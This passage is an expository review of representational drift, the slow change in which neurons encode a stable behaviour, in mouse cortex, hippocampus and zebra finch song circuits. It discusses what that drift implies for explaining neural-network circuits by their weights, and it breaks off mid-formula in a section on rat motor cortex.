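# Representational drift in brains and neural networks, and what it means for explaining circuits by their weights

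## What representational drift is, and what it would have to disturb

Representational drift is a gradual change in which neurons respond to something, or in how they respond, while the behaviour that depends on those neurons stays the same. For example, when a mouse has learned to run a maze for a reward, one neuron may fire on most runs as the mouse passes a certain stretch of corridor. A month later, that neuron may be quiet there and other neurons may fire instead, though the mouse runs the maze as well as before. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, tracked such neurons in a region of cortex that the mice needed for the task, over weeks of steady performance. Other groups have reported similar change elsewhere in the mouse brain and, more recently, in artificial neural networks.

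Representational drift matters for how we explain what a network does, whether the network is biological or artificial. Explanations often identify particular units and the connections between them as the mechanism of a behaviour. If the units can change roles while the behaviour continues, such an explanation may soon be out of date, or may have identified something the behaviour never specifically depended on. How serious this problem is depends on exactly what drifts, so the terms need careful definition.

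### Neurons, weights and readouts

A neuron is a cell that signals with brief electrical pulses. It receives pulses from other neurons at junctions called synapses, and some synapses affect it more strongly than others. The strength of a connection is called its weight. An artificial neural network is modeled on this arrangement, but its units hold numbers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the units that feed it, then passes the result through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the weights.

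Tuning is how strongly one neuron responds to each of a range of stimuli or situations. Place cells in the hippocampus, for example, are tuned to the animal's position. A representation is the pattern of activity across a group of neurons or units that correlates with a particular stimulus, place, action or concept. *Causes and consequences of representational drift* (Rule, O'Leary and Harvey, 2019) similarly uses the word for activity that correlates with what the animal senses, does or has in mind. Such a correlation does not by itself show that the animal uses the activity for anything.

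Neural activity affects behaviour only if something uses it. A readout, or decoder, is a rule that recovers a stimulus or action from the activity of many neurons, usually by taking a weighted sum. Neurons further along in the brain apply their own readout through the synapses that receive this activity. Experimenters also fit decoders on a computer to find out what information a set of recorded neurons carries. Only the fitted decoders can be inspected directly, and much of the argument about drift is about how far one can infer the brain's own readouts from them.

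### What counts as drift

*Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization* describes drift as continued change in the tuning of single neurons long after an animal has acquired a good representation, even though neurons tuned to an unchanging world might be expected to keep the same activity. Three conditions distinguish drift from similar changes: performance is stable, conditions are unchanged, and the change accumulates over time. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) formalizes these conditions for a simple layered network. Let *x* be the input, *y* the output, and *h* the activity in some layer, which equals the previous layer's activity multiplied by the weights *w*, plus a noise term ε that averages out over time. Drift occurs when *h* differs between two dates because *w* has changed, although *x* and *y*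 have not.

Stable performance separates drift from learning and forgetting. Learning and forgetting also change representations, often drastically, but they make the animal or network better or worse at the task. The requirement of stable performance applies to each task separately. If a mouse's representation of one maze shifts while the mouse learns something new in another, and it still runs the first maze equally well, the shift counts as drift, even if the new learning caused it.

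The requirement that conditions stay unchanged is hard to meet. Touchstone (2025) reports a mouse study by groups at Northwestern and Illinois in which the path and surroundings stayed identical from day to day, yet the set of active place-coding neurons changed. But an experimenter who controls the surroundings only partly controls what the animal does in them. In *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) had fourteen people look freely at natural images in six sessions over two to four weeks, with some images repeated. The further apart two sessions were, the more the pattern of fixations differed. The same picture can therefore produce different visual input each week, and neural activity that faithfully tracks this input would appear to drift.

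Drift differs from momentary noise because it accumulates. A neuron's response varies from one run to the next with the animal's attention, the neuron's own readiness to fire, and chance events at the synapse. This variation comes and goes, so it makes two recordings a month apart differ about as much as two recordings a day apart, whereas drift makes the difference grow with the interval. Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey (2022), in *Representational drift*, describe recordings in which only a small number of neurons change from one day to the next, mostly in discrete jumps, and over weeks the jumps add up until a largely new pool of neurons carries the representation. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* distinguishes change that accumulates as a random walk, which one would expect if synapses simply come and go, from change that accumulates in a direction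 set by the animal's experience.

Van der Veldt and colleagues include a change of weights in their definition of drift. This is the part of the definition that matters most for explanations by weights, but it is open to dispute, because recordings of the kind described so far show activity, which may change for other reasons. Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, simulated networks in which every weight stayed fixed and only the neurons' excitability, the ease with which a given input makes them fire, varied from day to day. Neurons dropped out of the representation and came back, and their neighbours' tuning shifted, to an extent that resembled published recordings. Because excitability in these simulations fluctuates around an average, a strict reader could call the result slow noise rather than drift. However, a recording that lasts a few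 weeks may be too short to distinguish a slow fluctuation from a change that never reverses. It seems safer to define drift by what happens to activity and behaviour and to leave the cause open.

"Drift" also has an unrelated meaning in machine learning. Data drift occurs when the inputs a deployed model receives no longer resemble its training data, and concept drift occurs when the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. In both cases the model stays the same, and the usual worry is that its performance will fall. In representational drift, by contrast, the network's internal representations change while its inputs and performance hold steady.

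Some neuroscientists have reservations about the term. Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey keep it for consistency with earlier work, but they point out that "representation" suggests an internal map of the world. A brain that has to turn right at a signal may need only activity that ends in a right turn, not a map of the signal. They add that physicists distinguish drift from diffusion, and that nobody has yet characterised the change well enough to say which it resembles. The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain* covers a meeting of roughly 100 neuroscientists on the subject. One attendee, David Leopold, complained that the phrase attracts people who work on quite different systems and then talk past each other. Another, Timothy O'Leary, compared drift to the way a country's foreign policy can stay the same for decades while the politicians who make it come and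 go.

### Two measurements, with four neurons

Experimenters mostly measure drift either by correlating the population's activity on one day with its activity on another, or by fitting a decoder to one day's activity and testing it on a later day's. An invented example with four neurons, A to D, illustrates both measures. A mouse has to turn left on some runs and right on others, and the table gives each neuron's average firing rate, in pulses per second, on each kind of run.

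| | Left runs (A, B, C, D) | Right runs (A, B, C, D) | Correlation with day 1 | Accuracy of the day-1 decoder | Accuracy of a decoder fitted that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 9, 5, 1, 5 | 1, 5, 9, 5 | 1.00 | 98% | 98% |
| Day 15 | 8, 8, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 8, 8 | 0.71 | 93% | 98% |
| Day 30 | 5, 9, 5, 1 | 5, 1, 5, 9 | 0.00 | 50% | 98% |

To compute the correlation, we list the four rates on left runs and subtract their mean, which is 5 on every day. Day 1 becomes (4, 0, −4, 0) and day 15 becomes (3, 3, −3, −3). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 24. Dividing that by the product of the two lists' lengths, √32 × √36, or about 33.9, gives a correlation of 0.71. Day 30 becomes (0, 4, 0, −4), and its correlation with day 1 is zero because every product is zero. Right runs give the same values. Real recordings never reach 1.00 even within a day, because responses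 are noisy, so a careful study also compares, say, the odd and even runs of a single session and uses the result as a baseline for the change between days.

On day 1, the decoder can subtract C's rate from A's and call the run "left" if the result is positive. The difference averages 8 on left runs and −8 on right runs. Suppose that the neurons vary independently from run to run, and that this gives the difference between any two of them a standard deviation of 4. The rule then errs only when noise pushes the difference more than two standard deviations the wrong way, so it is right about 98% of the time. By day 15, the average difference has shrunk to 6 and accuracy has fallen to 93%. By day 30, A and C fire equally on both kinds of run, and the rule does no better than chance. The neurons still carry the information, though, and a new rule that subtracts D's rate from B's is right 98% of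 the time. Turnover, the share of the neurons that first carried the representation but no longer do, is 100%, because B and D have replaced A and C.

The correlation can fall without the readout becoming less accurate. Suppose that by day 15 the rates had instead become (9, 9, 1, 1) on left runs and (1, 1, 9, 9) on right runs. The correlation with day 1 is again 0.71, but A and C have not changed, so the old rule still gives a difference of 8 and is still right 98% of the time. Only neurons that this readout doesn't use have changed. More generally, activity can change in directions that don't affect a readout, and *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* calls the set of such directions a null coding space. A low correlation therefore shows that activity has changed, but not whether the change would affect anything downstream.

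A failing decoder is stronger evidence, but it too has limits. When Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues tested decoders up to 20 days after fitting them, accuracy fell with the interval. It was higher when the decoder used more neurons, so the size of the drop depends partly on how many cells the experimenter recorded. A fitted decoder also differs from the brain's own. In simulations by Haimerl and Machens, decoders fitted under one setting of excitability did poorly under others, even though the network's built-in readout never changed and continued to work. A fitted decoder uses whatever distinguishes left from right on the day of fitting, including chance differences particular to that day, and one trained across many days did much better. The 50% in the table would therefore show that the experimenter has to refit the decoder, but it would not establish whether the mouse has to make a similar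 adjustment.

### Circuits and explanation by weights

Neuroscientists call almost any set of connected neurons a circuit. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained artificial networks compute internally, use the word more narrowly. Much of their usage comes from the essay *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). *Zoom In* presents three claims, which it labels speculative, and draws most of its examples from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images.

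The opening claim is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and that people can understand them. A feature is a direction in a layer's activity, or a weighted combination of the layer's neurons. Often a single neuron represents a feature, as with the neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle. But another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, and in such cases a combination of neurons may be a better unit of study than any single one.

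Weights connect features into circuits, which here means sets of features and the weights between them that are small enough to study. Olah and colleagues trace how a curve detector gets its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The connection between two such neurons is a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. When the two neurons prefer the same angle, the positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. When the earlier neuron prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along that curve are negative. These weights can be read as a procedure that checks each point along the possible curve for a short piece of curve running the right way, and counts pieces running the wrong way as evidence against it.

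The remaining claim is universality, which holds that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. "Zoom In" calls its evidence for this claim anecdotal. It reports curve detectors in four image networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, but no systematic comparison of their circuits. It also says that circuits research could survive if universality were false, but does not say the same of the claims about features and circuits.

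A weights-based account of a behaviour names particular units and the weights between them as its mechanism. There is a good case for explaining networks this way. Such an account can be proved wrong, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when someone edits its weights. Olah and colleagues carried out a demanding test of this kind of account on the curve detectors. They set all the weights by hand, according to their understanding of how the detectors work, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals. The account also applies only to a given network with given weights, and the weights of a finished model stay the same until somebody trains it further.

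Drift seems to be a problem for explaining circuits by their weights because brains keep changing, as do networks in training. For the four neurons, the weights-based account on day 1 would be that the mouse's choice depends on A with a weight of +1 and on C with a weight of −1, and this would be correct. By day 30 every detail of that description is wrong, yet the mouse still turns the right way. The procedure has arguably survived, since the readout still subtracts one neuron's activity from another's, but the account was supposed to specify units and weights, and those have changed. In real brains, the connections themselves also turn over. Rule and colleagues note that all the dendritic spines in the hippocampus, the small protrusions on which many synapses sit, are expected to be replaced within several weeks. They take this instability as a challenge to the view that memory corresponds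 directly to synaptic connections and the responses of individual neurons. But the weights-based account combines several claims, and drift need not count equally against all of them.

Researchers can study this in artificial networks in a way they can't in brains, because they can save a network and return to it later. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights at one moment of training, and a series of checkpoints lets researchers repeat the same measurements on the same network at many points in training. Ablation removes a unit's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average value, to see which behaviour suffers. Comparing ablations at two checkpoints can show whether a behaviour still depends on the same units.

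A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. It is the same tool as the fitted decoder in the mouse experiments, and researchers can likewise fit it at one checkpoint and test it at another. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to express the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use it where single units respond to several unrelated things. Because it learns its dictionary from the activations of one set of weights, further training of the first network may leave the dictionary out of date.

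## Recordings that find drift in the mouse brain

To show that a representation has drifted in an animal, experimenters have to find the same neurons again days or weeks later and record them under the same conditions, because they can't save a checkpoint of a mouse's brain as they can of a neural network. They either film the neurons or leave electrodes in place among them.

### Following the same cells for weeks

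Experimenters film the neurons using calcium imaging. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so they give the neurons a gene for a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium. A microscope can then film hundreds or thousands of cells through a small window in the skull, or through a thin lens that reaches deeper tissue. Some mice have their heads clamped under a large microscope while they watch a screen or run through a virtual scene. Others move around freely, carrying a microscope that weighs under two grams.

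Because the film shows where each cell lies, experimenters can recognise it later. In *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, Marks and Goard (2021) used blood vessels as landmarks to return to the same patch of tissue each week and corrected small misalignments with software. They then inspected every candidate cell by eye in every session and found that 4,143 of the 5,689 were distinct enough to use.

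Larger recordings need an automatic method. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, wrote software that searches within 34.5 micrometres of each cell for one with a similar outline in another session. It estimates the probability that the two are the same neuron and accepts the match if this is at least one half. The software matched about half of the cells between any two sessions, but only roughly 100/N percent across N sessions, or about 7% across 14.

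A cell that goes missing may therefore have fallen silent, or the software may have failed to match it. A gradual loss of signal would lower the total number of detected cells, so one check is whether that number declines. It did not decline in *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift* (2025), which reports hundreds of sessions from six mice, with about 440 to 490 cells in each, depending on the environment.

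Calcium imaging is slow. Driscoll and colleagues recorded 5.3 images per second, far too few to separate one pulse from the next. Electrodes give better timing because they pick up the voltage pulses of nearby neurons directly. The experimenter then sorts the pulses into cells by their shape. But without an image of the cells, if the electrode shifts slightly overnight, it is hard to tell whether a pulse comes from yesterday's neuron or its neighbour. Marks and Goard add that electrode studies have often followed few neurons and probably oversample those that fire a lot, which may make a population look more stable than it is.

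### Place cells in the hippocampus

The hippocampus was an early test case because its place cells have simple tuning. Each fires mainly in one part of the animal's surroundings, its place field. In *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes*, Ziv, Burns and colleagues (2013) trained mice to run back and forth along a straight track and imaged them in ten sessions over 45 days. They followed 515 to 1,040 cells per mouse in CA1, a subregion of the hippocampus.

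A different subset of the cells represented the track each day, and any two subsets shared only about 15 to 25% of their cells. But the shared cells had the same place fields on both days, and Ziv and colleagues found that they were enough to preserve an accurate representation of position over weeks. So most of the change was in which cells took part. This is roughly what one would expect if a cell's inputs stayed strongest at one place while its readiness to fire rose and fell, as in the simulations by Haimerl and Machens.

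Other recordings from CA1 suggest that place fields move as well. *Place Cells in Head-Fixed Mice Navigating a Floating Real-World Environment* (2021) reports on 803 cells over eight days on a circular track. Only about 4% were sensitive to place in every session, and many cells that stayed place cells from one session to another changed where they fired. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* (2022) describes experiments in which most cells changed their firing rates or field locations within days. By several measures, maps of one environment at different times differed as much as maps of different environments. A minority of cells kept their tuning for months, at least under some circumstances.

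In the eight-day study, the chance that a place cell would be a place cell again in a later session did not depend on the time between the two sessions. This looks more like noise than drift, because drift accumulates. But the study notes that Ziv and colleagues saw this chance fall with time over their much longer recordings, so a week may be too short to tell drift from noise.

Changes caused by learning could also be mistaken for drift. In *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory* (2015), mice therefore practised on two tracks for 8 to 11 days, until they ran at least 60 laps on each for two days in a row. Imaging then took place every other day for two weeks and covered more than 1,000 cells per mouse.

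Electrode recordings also show drift in CA1, so it isn't specific to fluorescence imaging. The review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* describes an experiment by Mankin and colleagues, who recorded from rats in the same box in eight ten-minute sessions over two and a quarter days. The firing rates of CA1 cells grew steadily less similar to those in the first session. Cells in the neighbouring region CA3 changed less.

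A mouse can run up and down a familiar track without using an internal map of it, so stable running doesn't show that the animal still uses the place cells whose activity has changed. Testing this requires a task that depends on the recorded area.

### Parietal cortex during a maze task

The task Driscoll and colleagues used meets this requirement. Their mice ran through a T-shaped virtual maze 4.5 metres long. The walls at the start had either black dots on white or white dots on black, and the pattern indicated which way to turn at the end. The mouse then ran past 2.25 metres of grey stripes that looked the same on every run, so it had to remember which way to turn. Training took four to eight weeks. The dataset the group released contains 182 recording sessions from five mice.

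Driscoll and colleagues found that each neuron's relation to the task was mostly stable within a single day but changed over weeks. According to the summary in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, 60% of the neurons with strong tuning to location in the maze changed that tuning within two weeks, and 80% did within 30 days. Some neurons lost their tuning, others gained it, and occasionally one changed its preferred location. If we sort the neurons by where they fire on day 1, they form an orderly sequence that covers the maze from start to finish. In later weeks, the neurons no longer fire in that order, but on any later day a different set of neurons forms an equally good sequence.

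This is probably the clearest case of drift under the full definition. The mice had finished learning, performed steadily, and needed the area for the task. The cells' tuning also changed, not just whether they were active. A list of the neurons responsible for remembering "turn left" would have been mostly wrong within a month.

### Odours, gratings and films

One might expect early sensory areas to drift less, because the smells and edges they respond to stay the same from week to week.

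Drift in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell, was a surprise. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2021), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, used implanted electrodes to follow neurons there in mice over 32 days. At any one time, the neurons' activity was enough to tell the odours apart, but a linear classifier fitted to the first day's responses was close to chance by day 32. Drift was slower for an odour that the mice smelled every day, and it sped up again when the daily exposure stopped. Making an odour matter to the mice by pairing it with a shock did not stabilise the response.

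The effect of daily exposure suggests that experience renews an odour's representation, or at least slows its decay. If synapses changed at random and nothing corrected them, it shouldn't matter how often the mouse smelled the odour.

Deitch, Rubin and Ziv (2021), in *Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex*, analysed public recordings from six visual areas. The imaging data cover nearly 60,000 neurons in hundreds of mice, each of which saw the same films in three sessions on different days. The electrode data cover nearly 100,000 neurons in 58 mice, but only within one session, so they can only show changes over minutes and hours.

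Deitch and colleagues distinguished between neurons becoming more or less active over the whole film and neurons shifting their activity from one moment of the film to another. They computed one correlation between days from the cells' overall rates and another from each cell's activity profile over the film. The correlation of rates fell significantly in all six areas as the number of days between sessions increased, while the correlation of profiles showed only a modest downward trend. Much of the visual drift over days in these recordings is therefore a change in how active each cell is.

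Drift also did not follow the order in which visual information flows. The primary visual cortex, V1, the first cortical stage, was less stable than LM, an area it feeds. Two visual areas of the thalamus, a structure below the cortex, showed a similar reversal. Deitch and colleagues found drift in every cortical layer they compared and in inhibitory neurons, which suppress the activity of other neurons. These results make it hard to argue that a particular layer or class of cells holds a stable code, at least in these areas.

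Marks and Goard's experiment narrows down what drifts. They imaged V1 in twelve mice once a week for five to seven weeks. In each session the mice saw moving stripes, called gratings, in twelve orientations, and then a 30-second film thirty times. About 20% of the neurons responded to both, so Marks and Goard could compare the stability of the two responses in the same cell.

For each neuron, Marks and Goard measured how well its average responses correlated between two halves of one session, *c*ₛ, and between two different sessions, *c*ₐ. Their drift index is

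(*c*ₛ − *c*ₐ) / (*c*ₛ + *c*ₐ).

A neuron whose correlation is 0.6 both within and between sessions scores 0. If the between-session correlation falls to 0.4, the score is 0.2, and if it falls to 0, the score is 1. Dividing by the sum of the two correlations keeps an unreliable neuron from counting as drifting just because its correlations are low to begin with.

Responses to gratings barely changed. Of the neurons with a preferred orientation in the first session, 96% preferred the same orientation or an adjacent one four to six weeks later. Responses to the film drifted significantly more than responses to gratings in every later session. A neuron typically responded at two or three moments of the film, and over the weeks some of these responses faded and new ones appeared. About 73% of the individual responses to gratings kept their size throughout, compared with about 54% of the responses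 to the film. Most of the film responses that changed became weaker.

Marks and Goard tested several possible explanations for the difference. They cut the film into short clips separated by gaps, as the gratings had been, and showed the gratings without gaps. They showed a few mice the stimuli only on days 0 and 42, to rule out an effect of weekly repetition. They also scrambled the film's images so that no objects remained, though in only two mice. The difference remained each time. In three of the twelve original mice, however, it was small or not significant, for reasons Marks and Goard could not identify.

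The same neuron can respond reliably to vertical stripes and unreliably to a particular moment of the film, so stability depends on the stimulus as well as the cell. This also makes some mundane explanations less likely, such as experimenters confusing a cell with its neighbour, which should make it look unstable for both kinds of stimulus. Marks and Goard suggest that wiring may explain the difference. Neurons that prefer the same orientation connect strongly to each other, which could keep their responses stable, whereas neurons that happen to respond to the same film frame are not connected in this way.

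This result is more encouraging than the parietal one for explaining circuits by their weights. An explanation that traces orientation tuning in V1 to particular cells and connections might still be correct two months later, even if a similar explanation of the film response were not.

It is also a weaker case of drift, because the mice in these visual experiments only watched and had no task on which their performance could be shown to stay steady. It is very plausible that a mouse sees the film about as well in week six as in week one, but nobody measured this. The next group of studies examines whether subtler changes in the animals' behaviour produce some of the apparent drift.

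### Relations between activity patterns

If the responses of single neurons change this much, something else must explain why the animal's behavior stays the same. One candidate is how similar the population's activity patterns are to one another. Suppose the population responds to two scenes in a film with similar patterns, and to a third with a very different one. All three patterns could change over a month while the first two remained similar to each other and the third remained different.

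Deitch and colleagues tested this by correlating the activity at each moment of the film with the activity at every other moment. They call the resulting table of correlations the internal structure. They pooled cells from many mice, since one mouse contributes too few. Over days the activity patterns became less alike, but the internal structure stayed the same, and it was more stable when they included more cells. Each visual area also had its own structure, which they could recognise in an independent group of mice. So the structure reflects how an area processes the film as well as which frames resemble each other.

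An experimenter with the whole table can see that the information is still there, but a downstream neuron receives only the weighted sum of its inputs.

### Can a fixed readout cope?

*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* examines this problem with the parietal recordings from the T-maze. Rule and his co-authors chose a linear decoder because it resembles a single neuron that receives input from a few hundred others. The decoder estimates the mouse's position as the weighted sum *M*ᵀ*z*, where *z* is the list of the recorded neurons' activities at some moment and *M* is a list of weights, one per neuron. They fitted similar decoders for the mouse's speed and the direction it faced.

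Decoders fitted afresh each day worked reasonably well. Their average position error was 47 centimetres, in a maze where guessing gives an error of about 1.5 metres. As few as ten well-chosen neurons could be enough to decode position fairly well on a given day, but the best neurons on one day were rarely the best on another. No mouse had more than 1% of its cells rank in the top tenth every day. Even neurons that kept their preferred location varied from day to day in how reliably they signalled it, so a fixed weight that suited a neuron one day could be too large days later.

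Decoders from one day again did worse on other days as the gap between them grew, but a fixed decoder need not come from a single day. Rule and his co-authors therefore searched for one set of weights that would work on all days at once, by minimising the total squared error

Σ_d ‖*x*_d − *M*ᵀ*z*_d‖²,

where *x*_d is the mouse's actual position on day *d* and *z*_d the neural activity. The recordings came from four mice and spanned 7 to 15 days, with 101 to 146 neurons that could be followed throughout.

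Such a decoder exists, though it did slightly but significantly worse than daily refitting. In one mouse over 12 days, its average error for position was still only about half a metre. It also did much better than it would have if the drift were random. Rule and his co-authors simulated populations whose relation to position changed by the same amount each day but in random directions, and a fixed decoder deteriorated faster on these than on the real data. They could match the real result in three of the four mice by restricting the simulated drift to between 14 and 26 dimensions, about a fifth of those available.

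So real drift partly spares the readout. To measure how much of it falls in directions that the readout ignores, the paper scores how closely the drift lines up with a given set of directions in the space of possible activity. A score of 0 means no more than chance, and 1 means perfect alignment with the strongest direction in the set. The average score was 0.15 for the directions in which activity changes as the mouse moves through the maze, which a readout of position needs. Random drift would rarely score above 0.07. The average was 0.36 for the directions in which activity already varies from run to run.

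These alignment scores indicate that drift mostly follows the directions of ordinary run-to-run noise, which any usable readout must already tolerate. A smaller component, though still larger than expected by chance, lies along the directions that carry information about position. Given enough time, this component would ruin any readout with fixed weights. The scores support only this ranking and can't be used to calculate what percentage of the drift is harmless.

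The remaining question is how much the weights would have to change. Rule and his co-authors gave each day its own decoder *M*_d but added a penalty for changing it overnight, minimising

(1 − λ) Σ_d ‖*x*_d − *M*_dᵀ*z*_d‖² + λ Σ_d ‖*M*_{d+1} − *M*_d‖².

When λ is zero, the decoder can be refit each day without constraint, and as λ approaches 1, it becomes a single fixed decoder. At intermediate values, changing the weights by about 12 to 25% per session was enough to bring accuracy close to that of daily refitting.

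This calculation uses all the days together, which no synapse can do, so the paper also tests a learning rule that updates the weights moment by moment. After each estimate, every weight changes in proportion to the error multiplied by the activity of its neuron. If the estimate is too low, the weights from active neurons increase slightly and those from silent neurons don't change. With average weight changes of about 10% per day, this rule roughly matched the fixed decoder fitted in advance to all the days. On the simulated random drift, the rule needed changes of 93% per day to do as well.

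The required change also shrinks as more neurons contribute to the readout, because the readout then depends less on each one. When Rule and his co-authors combined cells from the mice into one artificial population of 1,238, the required change levelled off below 4% per day. A real cortical neuron typically has at least ten times as many inputs as the 100 to 200 neurons in the main analysis, so the lower figure may be more accurate.

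I would put most weight on the comparison with random drift, since it relies more on the data than on assumptions about synapses. The percentages are less certain because they are estimates of how much synaptic change would be enough, and nobody measured a readout neuron in these mice to see whether its synapses changed at all. The learning rule also uses the mouse's true position to correct errors constantly. Rule and his co-authors hypothesize that the brain might get an equivalent signal from mismatches with the outside world or between brain areas.

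If the hypothesis is right, a readout of parietal activity keeps working because its weights change, like the refitted decoder in the four-neuron example.

### Drift across several cortical areas at once

The recordings described so far treat each area separately, although areas must still be able to use each other's signals as those signals change. In a preprint, Peters and colleagues describe recording four areas simultaneously: visual, motor and somatosensory cortex, and the retrosplenial cortex, which takes part in navigation. The wide view required a heavy microscope, so they hung it from a robotic arm that sensed the forces from the mouse's head and moved with it. Six mice walked around a figure-8 maze in 13 or 14 sessions over 47 days, and the group identified more than 110,000 different neurons.

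The correlation between the population's activity in different sessions averaged 0.47 for neighbouring sessions and 0.12 for the most distant ones. An exponential curve fitted the decline best, with a time constant of about 9.5 sessions, or roughly 33 days, in which the correlation would fall to about 37% of its starting value. The curve showed no sign of levelling off above zero, so there was no evidence of a permanent core of stable activity, though 47 days is too short to see the correlation reach zero.

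All four areas declined at nearly the same rate. That could be a coincidence of similar tissue ageing in similar ways, so Peters and colleagues also checked whether the areas departed from the curve together. When the visual cortex changed unusually much between two sessions, the motor cortex generally did too. These departures were positively correlated for every pair of areas in every mouse where they could make the comparison, with an average correlation of 0.66. The average was still 0.49 after they removed what the mouse's recorded movements could predict and left out the first three sessions. They acknowledge that something common to a whole session, such as image quality or the animal's general state, could also produce this result.

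To find out what kind of change separates one session from another, they then divided the maze into 36 stretches and computed how similar the activity in each stretch was to the activity in every other, much as Deitch and colleagues did for moments in a film. These similarities hardly changed between sessions. Their correlation averaged 0.96, falling only from 0.97 for neighbouring sessions to 0.94 for the most distant. A change that preserves similarities like this is approximately an orthogonal transformation, which is a rotation of the whole set of patterns, possibly combined with a mirror reflection. It keeps the distances and angles between patterns the same, although every neuron's activity may change. When Peters and colleagues applied the best such transformation for each pair of sessions, the correlation between the sessions' activity rose from 0.33 to 0.98.

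The second figure mostly repeats the finding that similarities are preserved. There are only 36 patterns, each a list of hundreds or thousands of activities, so some rotation or reflection will line up two sets of patterns exactly whenever the distances within one set equal those within the other. The procedure also inflates the correlation somewhat, since it brought even shuffled activity to 0.50, higher than the real sessions had before alignment. A stricter test would find the rotation from some stretches of the maze and use it to predict activity in the others.

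Similarities can also be preserved in more than one way. If an entirely new set of neurons took over, each tuned to a random stretch of the maze, neighbouring stretches would still evoke similar patterns and distant ones different patterns, so the table of similarities would be much the same. The term "orthogonal transformation" describes how two sessions are related, but it doesn't show that anything in the brain rotates the population as a unit. Conditions were also not perfectly constant, because the reward moved from the left side of the maze to the right after the tenth session.

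Preserved distances alone wouldn't keep a mouse on course. In the four-neuron example, left and right runs were as far apart on day 30 as on day 1, yet the old decoder did no better than chance. A readout fails unless its weights change to follow the rotation. Because the geometry is preserved, a weighted sum with updated weights can still extract the information. If the areas really do drift together, updating the weights might also be easier than if each area drifted separately, but Peters and colleagues did not test this.

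### From activity to synapses

These recordings all measure activity, and none of them establishes the change in weights that van der Veldt and colleagues include in their definition of drift.

Suppose a neuron receives an input of 10 through a synapse of weight 0.5 and fires according to how far the product exceeds a threshold of 3. Its output is 10 × 0.5 − 3 = 2. A month later the neuron is silent. The weight may have dropped to 0.3, the input may have dropped to 6 because neurons further upstream drifted, or the threshold may have risen to 5 because the cell became less excitable. The output is zero in all three cases, so a microscope recording of the cell's activity can't show which change occurred.

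Correlations between neurons don't show how the neurons are connected either. The functional connectivity that Peters and colleagues report measures how much more strongly a neuron's activity correlates with that of nearby cells than with that of distant ones. Two neurons can be active together because one drives the other or because a third drives both.

Synaptic changes may not explain all of the drift in these recordings. Deitch and colleagues found that the neurons' overall activity levels drifted even while the screen showed nothing, which they attribute to gradual changes in excitability. They also found that changes in a cell's overall rate were largely independent of changes in its tuning, and suggest that excitability may govern the rate and synapses the tuning.

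*Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells* (2025) links activity to synapses directly. In mice running through a virtual corridor, about half of the CA1 cells were silent in any given session. Over six days, individual cells changed their activity and tuning, while the proportions of silent cells and place cells stayed constant. Excitatory synapses were larger on place cells than on silent cells. Synapse size therefore correlates with whether a cell takes part in the representation, but comparing the two groups can't show whether the synapses grew before a cell became a place cell, or afterwards because it had been active.

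## Recordings that find stability, and other explanations of the change

Some neurons keep the same tuning for weeks or months. Most well-documented cases come from brain areas that control movement. These cases show that a stable behaviour can depend on particular neurons with lasting roles, which is what a weights-based account assumes. They also suggest that some reported drift may come from imprecise recording or from small changes in the animals' behaviour.

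### Zebra finch song

An adult male zebra finch sings the same song for the rest of its life, and the song's timing varies by less than 2% from one rendition to the next. Only a few muscles produce the song, so the bird has essentially one way to get it right. In most other movements, an animal can reach the same result in different ways, and its neural activity may change for that reason alone. The song depends on HVC, an area of the forebrain. About half of the neurons that carry HVC's output fire during the song, in short bursts at fixed moments, and the sequence of bursts covers the whole song.

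Katlowitz, Picardo and Long (2018), in *Stable Sequential Activity Underlying the Maintenance of a Precisely Executed Skilled Behavior*, imaged HVC in eight birds and followed 339 neurons for 2 to 57 days. They could time the bursts of 333 neurons, and in 321 of those (96.4%) the number of bursts stayed the same in every session. Only four neurons fell silent. The timing of a burst typically varied by 13 milliseconds between sessions, about 1.5% of the length of the song. Part of that variation is measurement error, since it fell to about 6 milliseconds for the bursts they could time best.

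These deviations didn't grow with the time since a neuron's first recording, so they look like noise rather than drift. Roughly 200 neurons are active at any moment of the song, so the bird could presumably tolerate some turnover, but hardly any occurred. The average neuron was followed for only about 12 days, but that is long enough to reveal drift at the rate reported for parietal cortex.

### A lever press in rats

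A zebra finch has a circuit dedicated to its one song, and most of the learning there happens in youth. Mammals use the same motor areas for many behaviours and keep learning new ones, so stability would be more surprising in them. In *Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system* (2022), Jensen, Kadmon Harpaz and colleagues trained six rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. The task didn't prescribe how to move, and each rat found its own sequence of movements and stuck to it. Electrodes recorded continuously for weeks from the motor cortex in three rats and, in the other three, from the striatum, a structure below the cortex that helps control learned movements.

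For each neuron, Jensen and colleagues computed the average firing at each moment of the movement on each day, and correlated these profiles between days. They then fitted the curve

ρ = β e^(−δ/τ),

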